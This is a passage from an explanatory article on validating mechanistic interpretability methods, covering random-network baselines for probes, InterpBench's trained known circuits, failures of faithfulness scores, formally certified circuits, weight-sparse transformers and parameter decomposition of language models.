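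The researchers tried this with probes on BERT, an older language model. A probe on any layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 BERTs with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a review depends on which words it contains, and the probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the same layers in the random networks.

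The other layers may still contain the information, but a probe's success there is no evidence that training put it there. A more specific test keeps some of the trained weights. In the small language model Pythia-160M, a probe on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in where places are on the map. Passing the trained embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they add something to the embeddings.

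For a circuit, the equivalent test would be to run the same search on randomly weighted copies of GPT-2 small. If the search found circuits that chose the right name just as often, its success in the trained model would be little evidence of what GPT-2 has learned. If it failed on the copies, that would show that the trained weights matter, but not that the model itself uses the circuit, because a search can also combine trained parts in a way the model doesn't.

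### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can test that further step on networks with a known mechanism. The compiler Tracr turns short programs, including the one that calculates the proportion of x's, into the weights of a transformer. Unlike trained transformers, these have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition, so a method that works on them may not work on an ordinary model.

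Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to have known circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Interchange interventions can train a network to follow an algorithm, but the original method leaves components outside the circuit free to affect the output as well. Gupta and colleagues also swap the activations of those other components, and penalise the network if its answer changes:

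$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the right answer for input $b$, and $V$ is a component outside the circuit, with its value taken from input $s$. The 16 main models were trained until every swap on held-out inputs gave the required answer.

Even these circuits are open to dispute, because some components outside them have an effect under zero ablation, though none do under mean ablation. Training makes these components' outputs constant across the task's inputs, but the circuit can still depend on that constant. Gupta and colleagues say their circuits may not be "entirely true", but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

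They then tested five search methods on the 16 main models. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it. ACDC scored highest, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because the gradients in these models are very small. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep, whereas earlier comparisons using circuits found by hand had shown the two to be about equally good.

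The models are tiny, and each performs only one task. The IOI model, for example, has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream with 64 dimensions. A method that fails on these models would probably fail on a language model too, but success doesn't show that it would work there.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness scores on ten of these models, as well as on Greater-Than. For each known circuit, they made versions of the same size by swapping some edges for others, then compared these versions with the original and with one another. They counted a circuit as the better of a pair if it gave the model's answer more often on new prompts under resample ablation.

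Faithfulness sometimes favoured the worse of two circuits. When the researchers also used resample ablation for the score, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons between altered circuits, depending on the task. With zero ablation on one task, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the favoured circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

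The same problem occurred among circuits produced by search algorithms. The table shows how often the worse of two circuits from the same algorithm got the better score under resample ablation.

| Algorithm | Known circuits | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep | 16.2% | 13.2% |

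Most of these mistakes were small. The preferred circuits agreed with the model 0.1 to 0.3 points less often in the models with known circuits, and 0.9 to 2.0 points less often in the language models.

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating the complement changes the inputs that a circuit receives, and a circuit may score well because it works well with the altered inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the normal signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, including on prompts they hadn't used to choose the set. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. The inputs can therefore determine which circuit scores higher. But the researchers tried up to 50 sets per pair, so it would help to know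 how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking.

Their results also show more directly that a circuit can match the model's outputs as well as the known circuit does without being that circuit. On all ten tasks with a known circuit, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. On one task they agreed 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit, although both had the same number of edges. The circuits EAP-IG found for each task all differed from one another, so at most one of them could be the known circuit.

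Some of the differences may be harmless, because the researchers converted the known circuits into edges by keeping every outgoing edge of each component, including edges that may do nothing. Even so, a circuit that agrees better with the model's answers is not necessarily closer to the mechanism the model was trained to have.

### Circuits with a mathematical guarantee

All of these scores come from a sample of inputs, and a circuit that matches the network on the sample might fail on an input very close to it. Hadad and colleagues remove this uncertainty for small networks. Their method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then checks whether any input in a given region makes their outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. If it finds none, it has proved that

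$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

where $f_G$ is the network and $f_C$ is the circuit with its complement held at fixed values. The region consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a particular photograph.

They used small image networks and zero ablation to compare this with a search that checks only sampled inputs. The circuits consisted of neurons for handwritten digits and, for the other data sets, of filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern.

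| Images | Size, ordinary search | Share that hold throughout the region | Size, certified search | Time, certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit is guaranteed by construction to hold throughout its region, and it needs at most a few more parts than a circuit found by the ordinary search, which took less than a second. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody can get this guarantee for a large language model.

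A second certificate covers the choice of ablation by proving that the circuit still matches the network on the chosen inputs when the rest of the network is set to any values that some input in the region produces. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation had this property.

A search that removes one part at a time can keep parts that could be removed together, as in the three-unit network. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a circuit that passes the test never makes it fail. Combining the two certificates gives the test this property, provided that the replacement values cover at least the same inputs and can come from any mixture of them. The search then ends with a minimal circuit, meaning that no group of parts can be removed without making it fail, though a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

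A proof that the outputs match doesn't show which part the network uses. In the network with output $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, $v_1$ and $v_3$ would each get both certificates for inputs from 0 to 1, because the other two units cancel whenever their values come from the same input. If the replacement values could come from different inputs, only all three units together would pass.

### Training a model to have separate parts

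Another approach is to train models whose parts are easier to separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

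The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance, roughly equivalent to assigning the right answer a probability of 86%. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient under this test.

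The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The neurons and head channels involved have only 41 connections, including the 9 in the circuit, so probably little else affects them.

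Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a value, averages those values over the whole text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this should fail on long lists, because more text dilutes the average. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the researchers hadn't used the error to find the circuit.

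The search selected circuits that do the task well without requiring them to behave like the full model, so it could favour a circuit that the intact model doesn't use. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication of the main results and evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's "true computations".

Sparsity may still make single weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

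The main drawback of sparse training is that, for a given total size, a sparser model is worse at predicting code. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A sparse model is also a different network, so its circuits aren't parts of an existing one. In preliminary work, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small mappings between their activations, so that the sparse model could stand in for the ordinary one.

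### Dividing up the weights of an existing model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* starts from an ordinary trained model. The company Goodfire published the work in May 2026. Its method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction in the activations, $V_c$, and writes to another, $U_c$. A separate network estimates which pieces matter at each token. The rest must be able to be turned down in any combination, fully or partly, so the researchers search for the combinations that do the most harm and train against them.

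In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. If these pieces are the model's real working parts, then a circuit made of whole heads divides the model in the wrong places.

The model's average prediction error, or loss, was 2.71, and lower is better. The last column shows how much of its training, measured in computation, the original model had completed when it predicted as well as each version.

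| Pieces left on | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8.0% to 11.8% |

With only the important pieces on, 2% of the total, the typical probability of the correct next token is about 20% to 27% lower than in the original model. This is a good result for so few pieces, but it doesn't match the original model's performance. The selection also changes from token to token, so no fixed 2% performs the function of the whole model.

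The changing selection raises the same concern as the random networks, because a network that picks 205 pieces out of 10,000 at every token could supply part of the answer through its choice. The requirement about turning down the other pieces guards against this. If the answer depended on exactly which pieces were on, leaving others partly on at random should ruin it, but the loss is lower than with the important pieces alone. Giving the method two or four times as many pieces also didn't increase the number it used, which suggests that this number reflects something about the model.

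But the guarantee fails under a stronger search. After 20 steps of looking for a harmful combination, the divergence from the original model was 0.83. If the original model assigned a token a probability of 100%, this divergence would correspond to a probability of 44% for that token. After 80 steps the divergence was 3.84, or about 2%, and after 160 steps it was 25. The researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but they haven't established how robust a faithful decomposition should be.
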